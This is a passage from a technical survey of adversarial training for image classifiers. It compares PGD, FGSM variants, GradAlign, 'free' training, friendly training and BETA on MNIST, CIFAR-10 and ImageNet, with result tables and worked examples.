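To check that jumps in the perturbations caused the roughness, Liu and colleagues moved the trained weights a short distance in both directions along a line and ran PGD at each end. Along a random line, the two sets of perturbations were very similar, and robust error stayed the same. Along the most curved direction, they were much less similar, and robust error rose sharply. Because PGD only estimates the worst-case loss, some of the jumps may be PGD switching between local peaks rather than a change in the true worst perturbation. This makes little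 difference to training, which uses whatever perturbation PGD returns.

Their remedy is to raise ε gradually from zero during training. The table shows the share of test images each network got wrong, averaged over several runs. The MNIST networks used an ε of 0.4 and the CIFAR-10 networks 8/255.

| Network | ε during training | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
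| MNIST, LeNet | constant | 1.56% | 10.86% | 15.18% | 19.58% |
| | rising | 1.06% | 8.79% | 13.91% | 17.05% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | constant | 28.25% | 56.19% | 58.18% | 54.37% |
| | rising | 23.56% | 55.88% | 57.74% | 53.66% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | constant | 18.62% | 54.97% | 57.26% | 50.59% |
| | rising | 18.55% | 53.41% | 55.69% | 49.66% |

Increasing ε during training helped in every case, but it improved accuracy under attack by at most about 2.5 points. On MNIST, it also made training work over a wider range of learning rates.

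The MNIST rows also show how far PGD can be from the worst case during training. The 50-step PGD attack used to train the constant-ε network raised its test error by 7 points, to 8.58%, while Square Attack raised it by 18 points. If the training images behaved similarly, many of the weight gradients came from perturbations weaker than the worst case. The gap also counts against the 2017 conjecture, since the network was trained against PGD and Square Attack used the same perturbation limit.

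### Why training works anyway

A step that raises the worst-case loss can still be useful. In the two-weight example, PGD's first step takes the weights to (−0.1, −0.2), where the other perturbation is clearly the worse one. The next step, against the gradient (1, −2), takes them to (−0.2, 0). The table shows further steps of size 0.1 for both methods.

| Steps taken | Worst-case loss, one gradient at a time | Worst-case loss, shortest vector |
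|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The single-gradient method zigzags across the kink but makes the same progress every two steps. The width of the zigzag is proportional to the step size, so a smaller learning rate late in training shrinks it.

This behaviour is well understood when the loss is convex in the weights, as it is here. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any single maximizer is a subgradient of φ. A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches φ at the current weights and never rises above it. A step against a subgradient may raise the function, but a short enough step brings the weights closer to the minimum, and gradually shrinking steps converge. The loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights,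 so the convex result is only an analogy there.

Averaging over images probably helps too. Suppose each image's worst-case loss is θ₁ + 2|θ₂ − *c*|, with the kink at a different *c* for each image, spread evenly between −1 and 1. For θ₂ in that range, the average over all images is θ₁ + θ₂² + 1, which has no kinks. At θ₂ = 0, half the images have the gradient (1, 2) and half have (1, −2). The average gradient over a batch of 128 is then roughly (1, 0), with an error of about 0.18 in the second number, so ordinary training steps in nearly the same direction as DDi. Averaging would not help if most images had their kinks at the same weights, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it leaves some roughness when ε is large.

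Mądry and colleagues argued mainly from experiments. During training, the loss on PGD's adversarial examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with sharp drops on CIFAR-10 whenever they reduced the learning rate. Those drops fit the zigzag explanation, though ordinary training often shows them too. The falling curves can't show that the true worst-case loss fell, because PGD both generated the training examples and measured the loss. Carlini, Katz and colleagues provide better evidence. They used an exact solver on a small MNIST network and found that training against PGD increased the average distance to the nearest adversarial example about fourfold.

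## Training with a weaker inner maximizer

Theory doesn't settle how accurate a training attack has to be, so researchers have tried training against weaker ones, which also saves a lot of computation. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, while FGSM training takes about twice as much.

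### A network that beat FGSM and lost to PGD

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with ε at 8 brightness levels. It correctly classified 90.3% of unperturbed test images, 95.1% under FGSM, and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. FGSM therefore made the images easier for this network to classify. An attack that solved the inner maximization could not do that, because the perturbation set includes the unperturbed image.

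Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, to which a network trained on them can overfit. The trained network's gradients had also become useless for a one-step attack. FGSM examples made on a separate, ordinarily trained network lowered the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 53.7%.

A loss that peaks partway along the FGSM step behaves this way. Suppose that moving every pixel *t* levels along the gradient's sign raises the loss by *t*(8 − *t*)/16. The slope at the image is positive, so FGSM jumps to *t* = 8, where the rise is zero. A trainer who uses only this point finds no added loss to correct. PGD with steps of two levels raises the loss by 0.75 at *t* = 2 and by 1 at *t* = 4, where it stops because the slope is zero.

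At smaller ε, the loss was often linear enough that FGSM found nearly the same perturbations as PGD. Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against at those values.

### FGSM from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got FGSM training to work at ε = 8 with a small change. They started at a uniformly random point in the cube, took one sign step of 10 levels, clipped the result and trained on it. They also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training: a learning rate that rises and falls once, and lower-precision arithmetic.

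The table shows CIFAR-10 networks trained with both techniques and attacked using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. "Free" training reuses gradients.

| Training | No attack | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 8 levels | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step of 10 levels | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
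| FGSM, random start, step of 16 levels | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

With the same fast schedule, PGD training did 4.6 points better than random-start FGSM. Wong and colleagues conclude that random-start FGSM is as effective as PGD training, which is true if it is compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for a larger network under a weaker attack.

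Most of the speed-up also came from the schedule. The original PGD recipe took about 83 hours on their hardware. With the fast schedule, PGD training needed 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, and FGSM training needed 6.3 minutes. The schedule cut the time by a factor of about 280, and replacing PGD with FGSM cut it by a further factor of 2.8.

On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, training with random-start FGSM took 12 hours and reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD attack, while "free" training took 52 hours and reached 43.3%. At ε = 4/255, FGSM training reached 30.2% and "free" training 31.1%. Wong and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network against PGD for comparison.

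PGD could have overstated the robustness of a network trained on such a weak attack, so they also used an exact solver on small MNIST networks. They trained one network with FGSM and one with PGD, both at ε = 0.3. The solver proved that 96.8% of test digits were robust at ε = 0.1 for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, but the proof covers only a third of the training limit because the solver couldn't finish at ε = 0.3. Under a PGD attack at ε = 0.3, accuracy was 88.8% for the FGSM network and 89.9% for the PGD network.

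FGSM training can be very sensitive to its settings. In 2017, Florian Tramèr and colleagues proposed starting from a random corner of a half-size cube and then taking a half-size step. Ten MNIST networks that Wong and colleagues trained this way averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Starting from a random point anywhere in the full cube and taking a full-size step raised the average to 86.2% and cut the standard deviation to 0.75 points.

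### What catastrophic overfitting looks like

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, studied it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8. For about 22 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so one step was solving the inner problem nearly as well as PGD did.

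Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how similar nearby gradients are with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its cube. Gradient alignment also fell, from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. A cosine near 1 means that the loss is close to linear across the cube. The local linearity error measures the same property using the loss itself.

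FGSM works for a while because alignment is high at the start of training, but training can then destroy that alignment. A ResNet-18 with random weights had an alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 for a random network with one convolutional layer, in the limit of many filters and image patches.

To see how, they trained a network with a single layer of four filters at ε = 10/255, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise. Slight noise in the image then switched many ReLUs on or off, which changed the gradient's direction. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

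Wong and colleagues detect the collapse with little computation by running a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch. They stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. Stopping early preserves some robustness but often sacrifices accuracy on clean images, as the second row of the table above shows.

### Why step size and epsilon matter

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. FGSM from the image changes almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network never trains on the values in between. Consistent with this, when they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations tended to lie further inside the cube than those for a healthy network.

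Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD during training and pushing every perturbation to a corner of the cube. The network reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Training only on corners can therefore work about as well as ordinary PGD training if the attack finds good corners.

They argue instead that a random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. The start sometimes leaves a pixel far from the face that the step moves it towards, so the pixel doesn't reach that face. For an image with *d* numbers and a step of *a* times ε, they prove that the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

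$$\varepsilon\sqrt d\;\sqrt{\tfrac13+\tfrac{a^2}{2}-\tfrac{a^3}{6}}.$$

With the recommended *a* = 1.25, the second square root is 0.89, so a perturbation at ε = 8 is about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7 levels. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the squared length, which is 21% smaller than for a plain step of 8 levels. If the random start helps only by shortening the perturbation, a plain step of 7 levels should work equally well. It did, giving 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for a plain step of 8 levels. All three networks used early stopping.

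The same reasoning explains why large steps fail. With a random start at ε = 8, robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10 levels and fell to zero above 11. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that plain FGSM with a step of 4 levels also avoids collapse. But a short step exposes the network only to perturbations inside a smaller cube, so the network is less robust at the full ε.

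A larger ε has the same effect as a larger step. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6 levels, and a random start extended that to 9. At 10 levels, random-start training ended at 0%.

The ImageNet results did not fit this pattern. Plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, whereas plain FGSM, whose perturbations are longer, kept 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so the difference may be due to chance, but shorter perturbations clearly do not always help.

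### GradAlign

If lost alignment causes the collapse, a trainer can try to prevent it directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a multiple λ of the following penalty to the FGSM training loss:

$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where η is a uniformly random point in the cube. The penalty is zero if the gradient points the same way everywhere. It ignores the gradient's length, unlike the CURE penalty from the section on curvature. It also avoids the iterative search that local linearity regularization uses.

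The next table shows average results over five CIFAR-10 networks per method, without early stopping. The attack is again PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at the same ε as in training.

| Training | No attack, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 8 | No attack, ε = 16 | PGD, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
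| "Free" training | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.16% | 47.76% | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both limits, and even at ε = 32, where the network was too inaccurate to be useful. A comparable FGSM network with the CURE penalty also avoided collapse, but reached only 25.38% at ε = 16. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's robust accuracy fell to 44.54% at ε = 8 and 20.56% at ε = 16. Random-start FGSM kept 42.80% under AutoAttack at ε = 8, less than two points below GradAlign.

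GradAlign's penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM. At ε = 8, a second PGD step is a better use of compute, because it takes about 1.5 times as long as FGSM and gave slightly more robustness than GradAlign. The penalty is worth the extra compute at ε = 16, where two-step training is unreliable. The two-step result there had a standard deviation of 14 points because some runs collapsed.

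Two steps don't always suffice at ε = 8 either, since two-step training ended at 0.0% in the experiments by Qin and colleagues described earlier. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute their better result partly to a short training schedule with a cyclic learning rate, which can act like early stopping, and partly to plain sign steps, where Qin and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer with momentum. So no fixed number of steps guarantees that training is safe.

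### Reusing gradients from the weight update

"Free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids a separate attack. A backward pass through the network can compute the gradients for the weights and the pixels together. The method uses both:

1. Compute the two gradients on the current perturbed batch.
2. Move the perturbation a full ε along the sign of the pixel gradient and clip it.
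3. Update the weights.
4. Repeat on the same batch, usually eight times, then move on to the next batch and keep the perturbation as its starting point.

The number of passes over the data falls by the same factor, so the total computation matches ordinary training. The attack is slightly out of date, because each pixel gradient is computed with the weights from before the update. The perturbation left over from one batch also has no particular connection to the images in the next. Wong and colleagues suspected that it helped only because it was nonzero, so they tried a random start.

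Repeating batches also slows learning. Wong and colleagues needed the equivalent of 80 epochs of "free" training to reach 45% robust accuracy, but only 15 epochs with FGSM and 10 with PGD. "Free" training and seven-step PGD both took about 17.4 minutes.

### Setting the number of steps by distortion

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts vary the number of attack steps during training. Their method, FW-AT-Adapt, monitors distortion, which is the length of the Frank–Wolfe perturbation as a fraction of the maximum possible length. High distortion means that the gradient's signs hardly changed during the attack, so extra steps would add little.

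Each epoch begins with a two-step attack on the first few batches. If the average distortion is above a threshold, the trainer halves the number of attack steps from the previous epoch, to a minimum of one. If it is below the threshold, the trainer adds two steps, up to a maximum.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts justify using fewer attack steps with a bound on the distance between the perturbations that short and long attacks produce. When two equally weighted steps give a distortion of 0.90, the bound allows the one-step and two-step perturbations to differ by 44% of the maximum possible perturbation length. This bound is loose, so the evidence for the method comes from its experimental results.

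They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for 30 epochs at ε = 8. The times leave out the ordinary training that came first.

| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 78.38% | 35.97% | 11.1 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 77.99% | 36.42% | 31.8 |
| "Free" training, 12 repeats | 76.50% | 40.97% | 27.0 |
| FW-AT-Adapt, threshold 0.865 | 83.31% | 41.80% | 11.5 |
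| FW-AT-Adapt, threshold 0.900 | 82.34% | 45.09% | 16.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.42% | 44.12% | 15.3 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 82.46% | 45.46% | 28.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 82.31% | 45.38% | 49.8 |

With the higher threshold, FW-AT-Adapt came within 0.3 points of ten-step PGD in a third of the time. It beat the one-step methods by a large margin, but they did unusually badly here. GradAlign, for example, scored eight points lower than in its original evaluation, after Tsiligkaridis and Roberts had to reduce its learning rate to get it to train. Two-step PGD was only one point less robust than FW-AT-Adapt on CIFAR-10, in slightly less time, and was slightly more robust on CIFAR-100 (21.99% against 21.64%).

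Going from five PGD steps to ten took 21 more minutes and did not improve accuracy under AutoAttack. At ε = 16, the same change raised accuracy by only 0.35 points, while going from two steps to five raised it from 16.49% to 22.27%.

### A stricter loss on the same weak attack

You and Lee leave the attack alone and change the loss that the trainer minimizes. Their bound on cross-entropy, introduced in the section on curvature, becomes a training loss:

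$$L_{\text{QUB}}=L(f(x))+\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\cdot\nabla_fL(f(x))+\tfrac14\big\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

Here *f* gives the logits, and QUB stands for quadratic upper bound. The gradient in the second term is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct class's entry, so computing it takes no extra backward pass.

If a two-class network outputs logits of (2, 0) and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.13. If a perturbation changes the logits to (1, 1), the loss rises to 0.69 and the bound is 0.87. If it changes them to (3, −1), the loss falls to 0.02 but the bound is still 0.39. Training on the bound therefore penalizes any movement of the logits, even movement that lowers the loss. This flattens the loss around test images, as You and Lee found.

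The bound holds only at the perturbation that the attack returned, not at a worse one that it missed, so a poor attack can still mislead the training. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs at ε = 8, with times for a single graphics card. Because You and Lee kept each network's best checkpoint, the table doesn't show any later collapse.

| Attack used in training | Cross-entropy | Hours | QUB loss | Hours |
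|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" training | 41.38% | 0.30 | 42.82% | 0.56 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.34% | 0.86 | 38.48% | 1.16 |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 0.58 | 47.00% | 0.70 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 45.75% | 3.02 | 47.33% | 3.27 |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41% | 0.89 | 48.35% | 1.19 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 48.33% | 2.34 | 49.91% | 2.64 |

The bound made random-start FGSM almost five points worse. You and Lee blame the low quality of its examples, which makes the bound enforce smoothness in uninformative places. N-FGSM, which starts from stronger noise and doesn't clip the result, gained 1.8 points and remained one of the fastest methods. GradAlign gained 3.1 points under PGD but only 1.6 under AutoAttack. Sriramanan and colleagues' networks with similar penalties showed the same pattern.

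FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), has the strongest one-step result in the table. It stores each image's perturbation and starts from it the next time that image comes up. With cross-entropy, it matched ten-step PGD training in 38% of the time. One gradient step per image is apparently enough if each step continues an earlier search, so that the inner maximization runs across epochs as the weights slowly change. The method has to keep about 150 million numbers in memory for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

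### A persistent adversary for language models

An attack that continues from one training step to the next has also proved useful outside image classification. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into many simple parts. For any text, the model should need only a few of these parts, and removing the others in any combination should leave its output unchanged.

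There are too many combinations of full and partial removals to try them all, so an adversary searches for the ones that damage the output most. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues use a persistent form of PGD that keeps its current removals between training steps and improves them a little each time. This takes far less compute than a new search. They were concerned that this adversary could get stuck and miss more damaging removals, so they evaluate the result with a new, stronger PGD attack.

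## Training with a more accurate inner maximizer

Most researchers who train robust CIFAR-10 networks use seven to ten PGD steps per batch. The previous section showed that training with attacks that take less computation gives nearly the same robustness, as long as it avoids catastrophic overfitting. If the inner maximization still limits robustness at ten steps, a better attack during training should produce a more robust network. Researchers have tried longer attacks, better losses and a different attack objective. On CIFAR-10, most of these changes have added less than a percentage point of robust accuracy.

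### Measuring how far PGD has converged

The loss alone can't tell a trainer whether PGD has finished, because the highest reachable loss differs from image to image. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, by Yisen Wang, Xingjun Ma and colleagues, uses a score called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a perturbation δ, with *g* the gradient at the perturbed image, the score is

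$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in S}\,(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\delta\cdot g .$$

FOSC estimates how much further the loss would rise if it were linear and the attacker moved to the best corner of the cube. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the gradient is (2, −1) and ε is 0.1, so the score is 0.18 after one PGD step, 0.06 after two and 0 after three. On the curved two-pixel loss, the score is also 0 at the lower of the two peaks, so FOSC can show that an attack stopped too early but not that it climbed the wrong peak.

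Wang and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks against 20-step PGD with different step sizes. Steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and the training examples for those networks had scores closest to zero, while the distribution of losses was almost the same for every step size. Twelve steps of ε/6 are enough to cross the whole cube, and raising the number of steps from 10 to 40 at that size hardly changed robustness.

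The scores were also lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so PGD converged most easily early in training. Wang and colleagues suspected that such well-converged examples were harmful at that stage, and replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. This made the final network more robust and improved PGD's convergence late in training.

Their method, dynamic training, builds on this result by stopping PGD on each image once that image's score falls below a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.5 and reaches zero by epoch 100.

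| Network | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD on a margin loss, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | PGD, 10 steps | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| 8 layers | Dynamic | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD, 2017 figures | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Dynamic | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The gain is two to three points under ordinary PGD but less than one point under the margin loss. The wide-network comparison also compares a new training run with figures Mądry and colleagues published earlier. Other differences in the training settings could easily produce gaps of this size. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that a slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points.

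Pang and colleagues also tested whether raising ε gradually from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs helps when training a ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell in every case, by at most 0.34 points. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had gained about 1.6 points from a rising ε on the same architecture, so the benefit probably depends on the other training settings.

Wang and colleagues support their method with a convergence theorem. If the attack always brings the score below some value *s*, the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss falls towards a floor proportional to *s*/μ, where μ measures how strongly the loss curves downward inside the cube. A more accurate attack would lower this floor proportionally. But the theorem assumes that the loss curves downward everywhere in the cube, and so has a single peak. This assumption fails for ReLU networks, as the section on Danskin's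 theorem explained.

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) later used FOSC as a diagnostic, treating a high score as a sign of a rugged loss surface. It argues that, for a single-pixel image, if PGD has enough steps to reach the edge of the allowed perturbation range and the score is still above zero, the gradient must have changed direction along the way.

### Stopping once the network is fooled

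Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, use a weaker attack throughout training. They argue that ten-step PGD often pushes an image far past the decision boundary into another class's region, and that a network struggles to fit both these examples and the clean ones. For two CIFAR-10 classes, 20-step PGD examples from the two classes overlapped heavily in the outputs of a small network's seventh layer, but they overlapped much less when PGD stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

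When the attack can fool the network on an image, friendly adversarial training looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that fool the network by at least a set margin. On other images, it still looks for the perturbation with the highest loss. In practice, PGD stops τ steps after the network's first error, with τ from 0 to 3. Clean accuracy kept falling as τ grew, while robust accuracy levelled off at around τ = 2. The method also saves computation, especially early in training, when a few steps are enough to fool the network.

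A wide CIFAR-10 network reached 89.34% accuracy without an attack and 46.82% under the margin-loss attack when trained with friendly training. It was two percentage points more accurate without an attack than the network of Mądry and colleagues, and equally robust. Zhang and colleagues concluded that robustness need not reduce ordinary accuracy.

That conclusion did not hold under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with three schedules for raising τ, keeping all other settings equal. Compared with full ten-step PGD training, the schedules raised accuracy without an attack by 3.2 to 4.0 points and lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD by less than one point. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points, from 48.51%. So friendly training did trade robustness for accuracy, and most of the loss did not show up under 10-step PGD.

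### Longer and better-aimed attacks

Friendly training shows that weakening a ten-step attack lowers robustness a little. To test the effect of strengthening it, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied the number of attack steps used in training from 1 to 16. Every network was tested with the same strong mixture of AutoAttack's gradient attacks and MultiTargeted. Successive increases added 2.59, 0.75 and 0.51 points of robust accuracy. The last gain is only about twice the standard deviation across ten identical runs of the baseline, which was 0.23 points. The rest of the study used ten steps.

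In other experiments, the gains from adding steps level off at about the same point. In the results from Qin and colleagues described earlier, going from 8 to 16 steps added 0.11 points, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts gained nothing by going from five steps to ten at ε = 8. This fits the curvature measurements, since a few steps get close to the maximum on a nearly linear loss.

Ten steps help more on harder data. *TAET* (2025) studies long-tailed datasets, where a few classes supply most of the images. Going from five steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.77% to 31.17% but lowered clean accuracy from 78.86% to 74.25%. An epoch took 54 seconds with five steps, 85 with ten and 208 with thirty, and the researchers chose ten.

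A better step rule can also help, at least on MNIST, where PGD was furthest from the worst case in the results covered earlier. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) replaced the fixed step size of ten-step PGD with a line search that chooses each step's length. Training this way raised robust accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71%.

Sriramanan and colleagues tested whether giving the attacker a better loss improves adversarial training, using one-step and ten-step attacks. Their one-step method, guided adversarial training (GAT), starts at a random corner of a small cube around the image. It then takes one step up the gradient of cross-entropy plus GAMA's extra term, and trains the network on the same combined loss. In every other batch, the attack drops the extra term to vary the examples. The ten-step version uses TRADES training, and in alternate batches it generates the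 examples with GAMA, using Frank–Wolfe steps.

| Training | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.12% | 43.14% |
| GAT, one step | 47.30% | 50.27% |
| TRADES, ten steps | 48.75% | 53.18% |
| TRADES with GAMA examples, ten steps | 49.62% | 53.32% |

With one step, the change adds 4 to 7 points, although some of that gain must come from the extra penalty in the training loss and not from the attack. With ten steps, it adds 0.9 points on the small network and 0.1 on the large one. Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that the strength of the attack limits one-step training, while the amount of data limits multi-step training.

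### An attacker with a different objective

In the saddle-point formulation, the attacker maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes, so training is a zero-sum game. Robey, Latorre, Cevher and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that the attacker and trainer should have different objectives.

The trainer wants to minimize classification error and the attacker wants to maximize it, but both use cross-entropy instead because classification error has no useful gradient. This works for the trainer because cross-entropy is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the error, so minimizing it limits the error. Maximizing it doesn't guarantee the attacker a misclassification, because cross-entropy can rise while the error stays at zero.

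Robey and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect maximizer fails. The two-pixel image (0, −1) belongs to the first of three classes, whose logits are −*x*₂, −*x*₁ and *x*₁. The attacker may move the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.8.

| Attacker maximizes | Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.80) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | correct |
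| Largest logit margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | wrong |

The highest cross-entropy comes from raising the scores of both wrong classes a little relative to the correct one, without either overtaking it. Unlike in the three-class example from the section on starting points, PGD would find the highest loss here, but the network would still classify the input correctly, so more steps or restarts can't help.

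Their alternative keeps cross-entropy *L* for the trainer and gives the attacker the margin, where *z*ⱼ is the logit of class *j* and *y* is the correct class:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big],\qquad \delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\neq y}\big(z_j(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big).$$

If the largest margin is positive, δ\* fools the network; otherwise, no allowed perturbation does. This holds for every network, but only if the attacker finds the true maximum. The new objective removes the mismatch between loss and error, but the search is as hard as before and remains NP-complete for ReLU networks. Danskin's theorem also no longer justifies the training gradient, because δ\* no longer maximizes the loss being differentiated.

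The resulting attack, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), runs one targeted search per wrong class, as MultiTargeted does, and returns the perturbation with the largest margin. BETA training then updates the weights on that perturbation as usual. On CIFAR-10, each attack step needs nine gradients, compared with one for PGD.

The main benefit that Robey and colleagues report is a reduction in robust overfitting, the gradual loss of robust test accuracy late in training. This is different from the sudden collapse of one-step methods. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested each with five attacks. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, both at the checkpoint that did best on validation data and at the last checkpoint. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images separately.

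| Training | Attack gradients per image | No attack, best | Lowest under attack, best | Lowest under attack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 10 | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 10 | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 45 | 87.02% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 90 | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 180 | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

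BETA training lost at most 0.4 points of robust accuracy between the best and the last checkpoint, while the other methods lost 2.4 to 4.2. Among best checkpoints, ten-step BETA beat ten-step PGD by only 0.7 points, although it used nine times as many attack gradients. That gain is uncertain because the test results were inconsistent. On the last PGD-trained checkpoint, Auto-PGD left 42.62% accuracy and 40-step PGD left 39.45%, although Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack. Robey and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack on these networks.

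They blame robust overfitting on the attacker's use of cross-entropy. But trainers can reduce it without changing the attacker's objective. Early stopping avoids most of it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, replace the weights after each epoch with a weighted average of the old and new ones, giving the old weights more influence as training goes on. They attribute the swings in robust accuracy during training to a decision boundary that moves too fast, and report that averaging reduces both the swings and the later overfitting. If changing the weights more slowly is enough to reduce overfitting, the attacker's objective can't be the only cause.

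### Data, network size and the attack compared

On CIFAR-10, researchers have gained more from data and network size than from better training attacks. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from another collection, labelled by a separate, non-robust network, and robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41% on the same architecture. The table compares this gain with those from the changes above and from A3, a small module that learns to rescale a network's activations (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*). All gains are measured under AutoAttack or a similar mixture of attacks, except BETA's, which comes from the previous table.

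| Change | Gain in robust accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Last increase in PGD steps, up to 16 | 0.5 |
| GAMA examples in ten-step TRADES, ResNet-18 | 0.9 |
| GAMA examples in ten-step TRADES, wide ResNet | 0.1 |
| BETA instead of PGD, ten steps each | 0.7 |
| A network with five times as many weights | 2.1 |
| A3 module, ResNet-18 | 3.0 |
| 500,000 extra images | 7.6 |

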